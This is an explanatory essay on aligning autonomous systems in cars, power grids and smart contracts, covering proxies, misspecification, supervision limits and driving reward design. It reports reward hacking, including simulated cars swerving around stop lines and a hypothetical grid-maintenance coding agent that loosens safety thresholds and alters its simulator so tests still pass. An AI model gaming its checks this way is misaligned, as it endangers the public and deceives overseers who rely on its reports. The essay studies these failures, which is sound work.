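# The alignment problem for autonomous decision-making systems in cars, power grids and legal contracts

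## What it means for a deployed system's goals to match human values

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an automated system to pursue what people actually want from it. Much of the writing on it concerns general-purpose AI, but it also arises wherever a machine chooses and acts without a person approving each step, as machines now do in traffic, on electricity grids and in financial contracts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who gives a machine a goal must make sure it is "the purpose which we really desire."

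Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane. The car can wait, perhaps for ten minutes, or cross the centre line and take a small risk of meeting oncoming traffic. Either way, its software has determined how much risk to take to avoid a given delay.

When several power stations fail at once, a grid controller may have to cut off some customers within seconds or lose the whole network. A rule that picks the districts easiest to disconnect will save the grid, but it may also cut power to people who depend on medical equipment at home.

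Aave is a lending service that runs as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them automatically when its conditions are met. Borrowers deposit assets as security, and the program lets others seize the deposit if its value falls too low relative to the loan. On 10 March 2026, two mismatched settings gave the program a wrong price limit, and it wrongly liquidated about $26 million from 34 accounts, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). A human lender who noticed the mistake would have waived the liquidation clause, but the program had no way to do so, and the borrowers had to rely on a promise of compensation.

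### Objectives and proxies

Every such system has an objective, which is the quantity or rule that its makers build or train it to satisfy. They may write the objective by hand or have the system learn it from data. Engineers call the objective a reward function when it scores each step or outcome and a learning system is trained to maximise that score.

Nobody can measure "a good drive" or "a fair blackout", so designers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, describe this process for a city traffic system. The people involved first agree on labels such as safety and residents' approval, then turn them into things they can measure, such as the number and severity of accidents, average fuel consumption, or average speed on selected routes at peak time. Each step loses part of what people wanted. For instance, average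 speed on the selected routes can rise while side streets become more congested.

Misspecification is the gap between the objective as stated and the aim behind it. A better optimiser does not close this gap and may well make the results worse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It circled one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. More training would only have made it better at circling. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the stated objective through behaviour that the objective's author did not want.

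Alignment is the match between what a system actually pursues and what the people it serves and affects value. A trained system can end up pursuing something other than the objective its makers wrote down, and a driverless car affects nearby cyclists as well as its passengers. The field uses the term more loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions were diverse and often shallow, when papers gave one at all. Some authors mean that two objective functions agree, others mean a broad moral goal, and the reviewers prefer to describe alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines.

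### Wrong goals and poor performance

A competence failure occurs when a system has a sound objective but fails to perceive, predict or act correctly. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied software accidents for nearly 40 years, gives the standard account in a column for Communications of the ACM. Any controller, human or computer, acts on a model of the process it controls, and accidents most often happen when that model is wrong. For example, a pilot may believe the aircraft is flying normally when it is in a stall, or a driver may not see a pedestrian. Their actions would have been right if the aircraft had been flying normally or the road had been clear.

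Can anyone tell the two apart from the outside? *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a statistical test, which splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and the paper equates it with consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. Variance is inconsistency from one attempt to the next, and the failures it causes look more like industrial accidents. The distinction is useful, but bias in a deployed system does not always mean that its goals are wrong. A car with a faulty map will make the same mistake at the same corner every day, which is pure bias, even though its goals may be fine.

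A minor crash in Phoenix shows how complicated it can be to match a system's goals to human values. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car, on its way to collect a passenger, pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole. The Robot Report, a trade publication, reported that the car was travelling at 8 mph and that the poles stood level with the road, with no kerb, beside yellow lines marking the path for vehicles. Waymo's recall corrected an error by which the software "assigns a low damage score" to the pole. It also changed the map so that cars would take better account of the hard edge of the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the filing with the US road-safety regulator, also lists a software update for poles and similar permanent objects, along with mapping improvements.

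The map error is a competence failure because the car had an inaccurate picture of the alley. The damage score looks more like misspecification, since the software scored hitting a pole as too minor and sharper cameras would not have changed that. But if the score was a prediction of how much damage a collision would do, rather than a weight on how much that damage matters, it was also a competence failure. The Aave liquidations involved both kinds of failure. The program acted on a wrong price, which is a competence failure, and its rule made no exception for wrong prices, which is a gap in the objective.

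### Which "human values"?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) builds on work by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who in 2020 separated several things that "aligned with human values" might mean. In practice, a system can easily be aligned in one of these senses but not another. One example is a passenger who tells a robotaxi, a driverless taxi, to get to the airport as fast as possible.

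If a passenger tells a robotaxi to drive as fast as possible, following the *instruction* literally means breaking the speed limit. The passenger's *intention* was surely to arrive quickly, but legally and without hurting anyone. The car could instead follow the passenger's *preferences*, which Gabriel divides into two kinds. Revealed preferences are what an observer can infer from behaviour, so if this passenger speeds and tailgates when driving, the robotaxi should too. Informed preferences are what the passenger would want with full information and clear reasoning, perhaps after learning how few minutes speeding saves. The passenger's *interests* are whatever is actually good for the passenger, wanted or not. *Moral and legal norms* concern what the car ought to do, and they are the only standard here that includes the claims of everyone else on the road by default.

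Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences apply directly to cars and grids. Many different reward functions fit the same observed behaviour, so inferring preferences from behaviour is unreliable. It is least reliable for emergencies, because people seldom face them and so leave little evidence of what they would choose. Hardly anyone, for example, has had to decide which district loses power. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so a household used to bad service may ask for very little. Gabriel instead favours principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, which doesn't require anyone to discover the true morality first. Finding such principles is hard, given how much the public disagrees even about driving.

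Zhi-Xuan and colleagues press the case against preferences further. Systems that learn what people want commonly assume that a person picks an option *c* with a probability that depends on its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U is a single number for how good an outcome is, and β sets how reliably the person chooses well, from pure chance at zero to perfect choice at infinity. One complaint is that people's errors are systematic rather than random. For example, people fear losses more than they value equal gains. The deeper complaint is that U can represent a person's preferences only if that person can rank any two outcomes, and people often cannot. Their preferences come from their reasons and values, and change as those change.

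With many people the difficulty grows. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi concerns a group in which everyone, the machine included, follows the standard axioms of expected utility and shares the same beliefs. If the machine must also respect any unanimous preference, its utility has to be a weighted sum of everyone else's:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility should get. He argued separately for equal weights, which requires comparing one person's utility with another's. When a grid operator responds to an emergency, people will argue mostly about these weights.

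Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people concerned have negotiated and agreed on. They still accept reward functions, which give a single score, for narrow tasks without sharp practical or moral dilemmas, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. Most of a car journey seems to qualify, but the decision about the van and the oncoming lane does not, and neither does a blackout.

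The argument against aligning systems with preferences is strong, but the alternative of aligning them with negotiated norms is less developed. Somebody has to convene the negotiation, and people who expect to lose from a rule have little reason to agree to it. The agreed norm must then take a form that a machine can apply, which again requires proxies.

### Degrees of autonomy

Noriega and Plaza call a system autonomous when it decides how to act without a person directly intervening in the decision. McKinlay and colleagues found that autonomy is among the most prominent reasons researchers give for worrying about alignment. Autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers have long graded it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its history of such grading with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment.

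Four degrees of autonomy are enough to describe systems in cars, grids and contracts. A system may only *advise* and leave a person to act, prepare an action and wait for *approval*, act unless someone uses a *veto* in time, or act *without review*, so that people find out afterwards. The step from approval to veto is larger than it looks, because the system no longer needs a response before it acts. If the operator has left the room, an action that would have waited for approval goes ahead.

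Users can approve a system's decisions without meaningfully reviewing them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades software agents by the role left to the user, lists disengaged users and meaningless approvals as an open problem at its second-highest level. At the highest level, the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. In practice, supervision requires that a person be able to notice a bad decision and stop or correct it in time.

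Cars have their own scale of automation, defined in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in limited conditions, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures within those limits, and at Level 5 it does all this without those limits. The levels describe the roles that the system's design assigns, so a driver who stops watching the road still counts as the driver.

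### Is this just safety engineering?

Many safety engineers see alignment as safety engineering under a new name. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that value alignment is only one type of system requirement, a statement of what stakeholders need. Safety is separate and means preventing harm, including harm from a system that does exactly what its specification demands. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement adds that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

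Leveson writes that, in her experience, "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Her remedy is to write better safety requirements for the whole system, including people and organisations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) extends this criticism to the newest AI models, arguing that their developers make too little use of established assurance methods when they write "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

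Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical for another reason, though they are concerned more with catastrophe than everyday error. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

The usual reply is that a system can meet its specification perfectly and still do what nobody wanted. This objection partly succeeds against Narayanan and Kapoor because, as Leveson argues, testing can show that software is consistent with its requirements, but not that the requirements are right. Testing also cannot cover every case. Leveson cites an estimate of 10⁴⁰ possible states for a single aircraft collision-avoidance system. Early trials will catch the robot that steals, but they are much less likely to catch a low damage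 score that matters only in an alley with poles at road level.

The reply has almost no force against Khlaaf and Leveson, because they already say the same thing. If the only worry is physical harm from a badly written requirement, the sceptics are right and alignment adds little beyond vocabulary. But a system can also fail without harming anyone, as when a car drives so cautiously that it never joins a busy road and is therefore useless. A trained system may also have no written requirement to inspect, so an engineer can only guess at one from its behaviour. And Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field defined by engineering methods excludes conceptual work on what a system should be aligned with. For example, whose power a grid cuts first is a political question that must be settled before anyone can write the requirement.

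### Five questions for comparing sectors

How hard all this is depends on the setting, and five questions bring out the differences.

1. Can the goal be written down? A loan contract states most of its terms in numbers, while "drive considerately" resists the treatment. Even explicit terms leave gaps, which is why some researchers compare reward functions to incomplete contracts.
2. Whose interests count? Noriega and Plaza separate the owner who commissions a system, the builder and the users, each with different values. Bystanders make a fourth group, and they usually have no seat at the table.
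3. How long is there to intervene? A veto that takes a minute to use is worthless against a decision that takes a second.
4. Can the act be undone? Aave's borrowers could get their money back. A pedestrian's injury is another matter.
5. Does anyone gain by exploiting the system? Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the world from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile outsiders. A flaw in an objective that does harm only by accident may stay hidden for years, but if it pays, people will go looking for it.

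## Why a wrong goal does more harm when nobody is watching

Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that when people cannot usefully interrupt a machine, its purpose must be the one its owners really desire. He meant machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the data to step in before it finishes. A wrong purpose does harm only until someone interrupts the machine, so when nobody can, the purpose has to be right at the start.

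An off switch helps only if the operator knows when to press it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. The machine need not be fast. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock, because the owner finds out six months too late that production should have stopped. The danger depends on how quickly the machine acts compared with how quickly someone who can intervene learns of its effects.

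### A model of the incomplete goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a deliberately simple model to work out how bad a wrong purpose could get, which Wiener did not do. In the model, a machine acts for a principal, the person or body it is supposed to serve. The principal cares about L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective is a proxy that covers only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources. The machine keeps raising its proxy as far as it will go.

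Write s for the state of the world, U(s) for its value to the principal, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the resource limit. Both U and C are continuous and rise with every attribute, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The main theorem concerns the states that are both possible and at least as good as some level u:

{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, then, loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. In that case, for any level of value, however low, and any continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it covers but omits at least one, optimising the proxy will eventually bring the principal down to that level or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The converse also holds, so if the set is not compact for some u, the guarantee fails for some incomplete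 proxy.

Diminishing returns are nearly enough to make the set compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of resource spent on it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, and some technical conditions hold, the set is compact. Most things people want from a car or a grid behave roughly like this. The result requires neither malice nor a bug, because the machine takes resources from whatever its objective leaves out.

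### Speed against safety margin

In a simple example, a car has two attributes, speed x and safety margin y, whose total cannot exceed 10. The car's objective is x alone, but the true value is ln x + ln y. Each extra unit of either attribute therefore adds less true value than the one before, and the true value falls without limit as either approaches zero.

| Speed x (the proxy) | Safety margin y | True value, ln x + ln y |
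|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The car starts out too timid, so the crude objective helps at first. A reviewer who cared about both attributes would stop the optimiser at (5, 5). Without a reviewer, it would continue, because its score increases more from 5 to 9.9 than from 2 to 5. The loss has no limit, since ln y falls without bound as the margin approaches zero.

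Suppose the system moves one unit from margin to speed every minute, reaching the best point after three minutes and returning to its starting value after six. Someone who checks every minute can stop it at the best point, but someone who checks every ten minutes will find the margin already gone. If the system moves one unit every second, even checking every minute is too late. The harm depends on how far the system gets between checks, although the objective is equally wrong in all three cases.

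### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider limiting the machine's impact. If the machine must hold every attribute omitted from its proxy at its starting level, and the proxy values the remaining attributes as the principal does, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. This is safe but can be useless. In the car example, fixing the margin at 8 keeps speed from rising above 2, so nothing improves. Such a machine is also hard to build, because it has to leave alone many things that nobody has told it about.

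The alternative is to let the principal update the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the machine off. Without further assumptions, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which takes from the omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the proxy. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, improvement is certain within some neighbourhood of the current state. The principal has to issue a new proxy before the machine leaves that neighbourhood, which limits how fast the machine may change the world between checks.

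In the car example, the reviewer has to update the request as speed (x) and margin (y) change. The sensitivities are 1/x for speed and 1/y for margin. At (2, 8) they are 0.5 and 0.125, so the reviewer should ask for more speed. Past (5, 5), margin has the higher sensitivity, so the reviewer should ask for more margin instead.

With three or more attributes, the principal can combine the remedies by naming the most and least sensitive attributes in each round and freezing the rest. Under standard assumptions about the shapes of U and C, this process converges on the best possible state. The result strongly supports supervision, but it requires a supervisor who sees the whole state of the world at every check and knows which attributes currently matter most.

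### What a supervisor supplies

A supervisor can stop the machine, correct its objective, or notice that the objective leaves out something people value. Real supervisors do all three less well than the principal in the model does.

Speed interferes most with people's ability to stop a system. Automatic equipment on a grid can act faster than any operator, as it did in the Iberian blackout of April 2025. The model also overstates what stopping achieves, because it assumes that switching a system off freezes the world in its current state. That is possible in a bottle factory, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway or a grid, where supply has to match demand at every moment.

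To correct a wrong objective, a reviewer needs time to ask why the system made a bad decision. A reviewer with a thousand decisions to examine can do little more than approve or reject each one, a condition that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation". Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to judge the work.

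Builders of AI agents, which are systems based on language models that act on someone's behalf, have mostly responded by limiting how long the agents run without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This supervision takes a lot of human time, and a system's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much. The same paper describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

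When problems are rare, people's ability to notice them suffers most. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of breast-cancer screening, found that readers were more likely to miss the same cancers when 1% of cases had the disease than when 50% did. Lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the rare cancers were mixed into what looked like real clinical work, while the common ones were in an obvious exercise. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of rare targets in laboratory searches.

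People supervising an accurate system may miss the few errors it still makes. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants checked boxes that a mock model had drawn around supposed targets. As the model became more accurate, participants' overall results improved, but they also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong thing. Similar lapses of attention have contributed to accidents with automated cars.

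In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people using a coding agent. Some of the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a requirement in the written brief. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These last samples are small, but they suggest that a visible failure keeps people alert only briefly. Skilled programmers did better, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

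Better displays may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and were more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. All these reviewers also knew what they were looking for, whereas someone looking for a value that the objective omits has no stated requirement to check against.

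Sometimes the proxy hides the problem. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a highly capable coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The utility's reports would look better every month until the blackout. Engineers can usually patch the objective once they have identified such a failure, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible failures to list in advance.

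### Where the argument is weaker

The theorem assumes a machine that never stops optimising, but developers usually train a system for a limited time and then freeze it. A driving program that settles at (6, 4) in the car example is slightly reckless, but it is worth 3.18 and does not get worse. Marklund and colleagues accept that frozen systems do not explicitly optimise anything in use, but leave open whether they might behave as though they did. Freezing helps less if the developer trains each new release harder on the same score, because the optimisation then continues from release to release, and people have to supervise it between releases.

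Not all attributes compete. Smooth braking can save energy and make passengers more comfortable, so an objective that includes only energy may also improve comfort, even though it was not designed to. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often further optimisation of a proxy ends up reducing the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points from small simulated worlds. They generated the rewards at random, so this figure cannot be used to estimate the rate in real engineering. It does show that a decline is common but not inevitable, and they found it more likely when the proxy was further from the true reward.

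A good deal depends on how wrong a score can be at its worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a proxy M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

When the goal G and the error both follow bell curves and G varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher values of the proxy M keeps raising G. In another example, extreme errors are much more common, and large errors tend to occur when G is low. The highest values of M then come almost entirely from error, and G falls to its minimum. An engineer who knows only that a proxy is accurate on average cannot tell which case applies.

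Limiting the optimisation can make an incomplete proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will beat acting with no information, however little the designer conveys about what people want. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof does not identify that level. Karwowski and colleagues offer a rule for stopping before further optimisation makes results worse by the true goal, which requires an upper bound on how far the proxy is from that goal. The rule prevented the decline in all their experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

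Hard constraints often take less effort than supervision. Suppose the car's margin may never fall below 4. The unwatched optimiser now ends at (6, 4), which is better than where it started and close to the best point. Any floor between 2 and 8 leaves people better off than at the start, while a floor of 1 lets the car reach (9, 1), worth only 2.20. This fits the theorem's condition that an omitted attribute does serious damage only if it can fall far enough. A constraint also works at any speed and doesn't depend on anyone staying attentive. But somebody has to think of an attribute before they can set a floor for it, so constraints cannot replace a person who notices omitted attributes.

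That person can also make things worse. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people to predict students' results in a maths test, using an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. Those who had to accept the estimate were wrong by 17.4 percentiles on average, and those who could adjust it were wrong by 18.0, a small difference. More worryingly, participants intervened less when the errors were largest, which is when oversight is most needed. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with the largest errors and 64% of the others, and made smaller changes when the error was large.

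The participants were not experts, had the same information as the model, and got no feedback on their performance, so the experiment is better evidence against token reviewers than against supervision in general. A control-room engineer, for example, may be able to telephone the power station for information that the software doesn't have.

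## Scoring a drive: what reward functions for self-driving cars ask for

Many research teams teach cars to drive by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and comes to favour those that earn more reward. The reward function gives a number to each step of the drive, often several times a second, and the score for the whole drive is the sum:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

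Training searches for the policy with the highest average G, where a policy is the rule that turns the car's observations into steering, braking and acceleration. An attribute missing from the sum has no effect on G, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes this situation.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains why driving is hard to score with a reward function. How good a drive is depends on progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. These come in different units, so somebody has to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as one hard stop. The people affected include cyclists, residents and other drivers, and the right weight for each may differ between regions.

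Even progress is hard to score. An obvious measure is the share of the route completed, but it gives the same average, 0.5, to a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and to one that cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. The value of half a trip also depends on the errand, since a passenger may be going to the chemist for urgent medicine or for a snack.

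Another problem is that crashes are so rare that even a large penalty for them barely changes the average score. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km or so. At that rate, a penalty of 1,000 points lowers the average score by only 0.12 points per 100 km. A small bonus for brisk driving could easily outweigh that loss.

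### Parked or crashed?

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. At least 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, adding rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving so that the learner gets guidance before it completes a trip. Some teams rewarded staying near the centre of the lane or overtaking, and others penalised changing lanes.

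Shaping can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. One team admitted that its racing cars took poor lines partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but they require the designer to keep the hints separate from the true reward. Eight of the ten papers examined closely used shaping, and none described keeping the two separate.

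The survey's simplest test compares a car that stays safely parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The scores could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of them scored the crash higher. This can happen when the reward for half a trip's progress exceeds the collision penalty.

A finer test finds the chance of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

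G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose a reward function gives 100 for completing a 10 km trip, −900 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 100p − 900(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.9. At that rate, the car completes nine trips for each crash and drives 95 km in total, including the 5 km before the crash. A car that crashes less than once per 95 km therefore scores better on average by driving than by staying parked.

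A designer who will accept only one crash per million kilometres needs nearly 100,000 successful trips to balance one crash, so the crash has to score about −10 million. If a trip is worth $10 to the passenger, that penalty amounts to $1 million. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020, so the penalty is too small for a death, but it is far too large for a dented bumper, and no single penalty can be right for both. Yet Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many reward functions that give every collision the same penalty, regardless of the speed or whom the car hit.

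Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score as well as a parked car. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate from published figures. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

One reason to keep crash penalties mild is that the car crashes constantly early in training, and it may learn never to move if the penalty is too large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. In practice, all eight teams that described their methods had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. The resulting weights reflect what worked with one algorithm in one simulator rather than a judgement about risk.

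Those papers are old, but mild penalties are still in use. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. On a 10 km trip this breaks even at p = 0.5, or one crash per 15 km. The paper's cars still crash in only a small percentage of test scenes, because arriving safely always scores higher than crashing and a capable car can usually manage it. A lenient break-even point causes harm when safety and progress conflict, as when the car must decide whether to pull out around a delivery van or set off in thick fog.

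### Getting round a red light in Tartu

A recent attempt to train a car for a real city gives a detailed picture of what a modern reward function produces. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope eventually to put the software on the road. They trained it by self-play, so the cars that each simulated car met in traffic were copies of itself. The main reward terms were these:

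| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint on the route | +0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the edge of the road at v metres per second | −C(1 + 0.1v) |
| Crossing a stop line while the light is red | −C |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | up to −0.01 per step |
| Keeping to the lane's centre and direction | small rewards and penalties per step |
| Moving forward at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step |

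The coefficient C is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each kind of penalty and each car, so the traffic includes both careful and reckless drivers. For testing, the researchers set every coefficient to its maximum.

They then ran the policies in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with its own scoring rules, and inspected 110 red-light violations by one of them. About 84% occurred because training and CARLA used different proxies for "don't run red lights". In training, a car ran a red light if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

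The remaining 16% were cases of reward hacking. The simulated stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the cars swung into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and ran the red light without a penalty. Perception and control both worked. The designers wanted the cars to wait, but the reward function penalised only touching a line.

The team also watched 117 stop-sign violations. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common there, so the reward had no term for stopping at either. In 62% of the violations the car had nobody to give way to, and in another 24% it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. So most of these cars broke CARLA's rule while driving roughly as the researchers intended.

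Further tests suggest that the cars had not learned what the signs mean. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, there were no crashes, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in one case. The cars had apparently learned to work out priority between themselves, which works with copies of the same policy but may not with a human driver who expects the other car to stop. At crossings, the cars stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the cars drove in front of them 15% of the time.

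Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red, which would close the loophole in the oncoming lane. They cannot yet write a reward for giving way because they have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded.

### A similar formula with far better results

The Tartu team based its reward on Gigaflow, the system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple. On three sets of CARLA routes, Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100, while the Tartu policy with the red-light problem scored 29, 17 and 23. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, which surprised Sisask and colleagues because, as far as they could tell, the two systems treated traffic lights in much the same way.

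There are several possible explanations. Gigaflow's network is about ten times larger than the Tartu policy's, and it trained on 9,500 years of simulated driving rather than 57. It also trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps. The rewards may also differ, because the Gigaflow paper mentions a penalty for running stop signs in its main text but lists only red lights in its detailed definition. No experiment has separated these causes. The comparison does show that one can't reliably predict how a car will drive from its reward formula without also knowing how and where it trained.

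Gigaflow's reward function can favour running a long red light. Like most such systems, it discounts later rewards, multiplying them by 0.999 for every 0.3-second step of delay. A car with 4 points still to collect loses about 0.13 by waiting 10 seconds and about 0.73 by waiting a minute. If the penalty for running the light is 0.5, the car scores higher by waiting at the short light and running the long one. The designers limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, so that cars with a high penalty never gained by running them. They report that the cars also wait at the much longer lights in some tests. A car would still score higher by running a long enough light, but the cars never had the chance to learn this in training. Resuming training with realistic lights could bring the problem back.

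Gigaflow's most striking result was averaging more than 3 million km between incidents. This was in simulated traffic where every car ran the same policy with its safety settings turned up, so the figure isn't comparable with the human crash rate. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found that their self-play policies rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves. With a simple reward, however, the policies caused about ten times as many collisions when the other cars followed a standard rule-based model. Neither a more elaborate reward nor longer training helped. This is a competence failure, since the objective stayed the same and only the other drivers changed.

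Random coefficients like Gigaflow's reduce this problem by exposing a car to more varied traffic. But Distelzweig and colleagues point out that the designer then has to choose the coefficients' ranges instead of their values. *SHRED* (2026) adds separate rewards for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, which should make the traffic more varied but also gives the designer more to specify.

The same driving can also score differently on different tests. In CARLA, running a red light is penalized nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The scoring in nuPlan, another standard test, has no penalty for running red lights and strongly rewards progress, so running one can raise the score.

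### Copying human drivers

A designer can avoid writing a reward by training the car to imitate recorded human driving. The car then learns habits that nobody has managed to put into a formula, but it also learns bad ones. Waymo runs a public contest that scores simulated drivers on how closely they match recorded traffic, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that a perfect score would require crashing wherever the recorded road users crashed. Imitation also gives little guidance in situations the recordings don't cover.

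Pure self-play has the opposite weakness. With only a reward for arriving safely, Cornelisse and colleagues warn, a car might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Their remedy is to fit a model to a small amount of recorded driving and penalise the policy for departing from it:

loss = L(reward) + λ · D(human model, policy)

Training minimizes this loss. L falls as the car earns more reward, D measures how much the policy's choices differ from the human model's, and λ sets the weight given to that difference.

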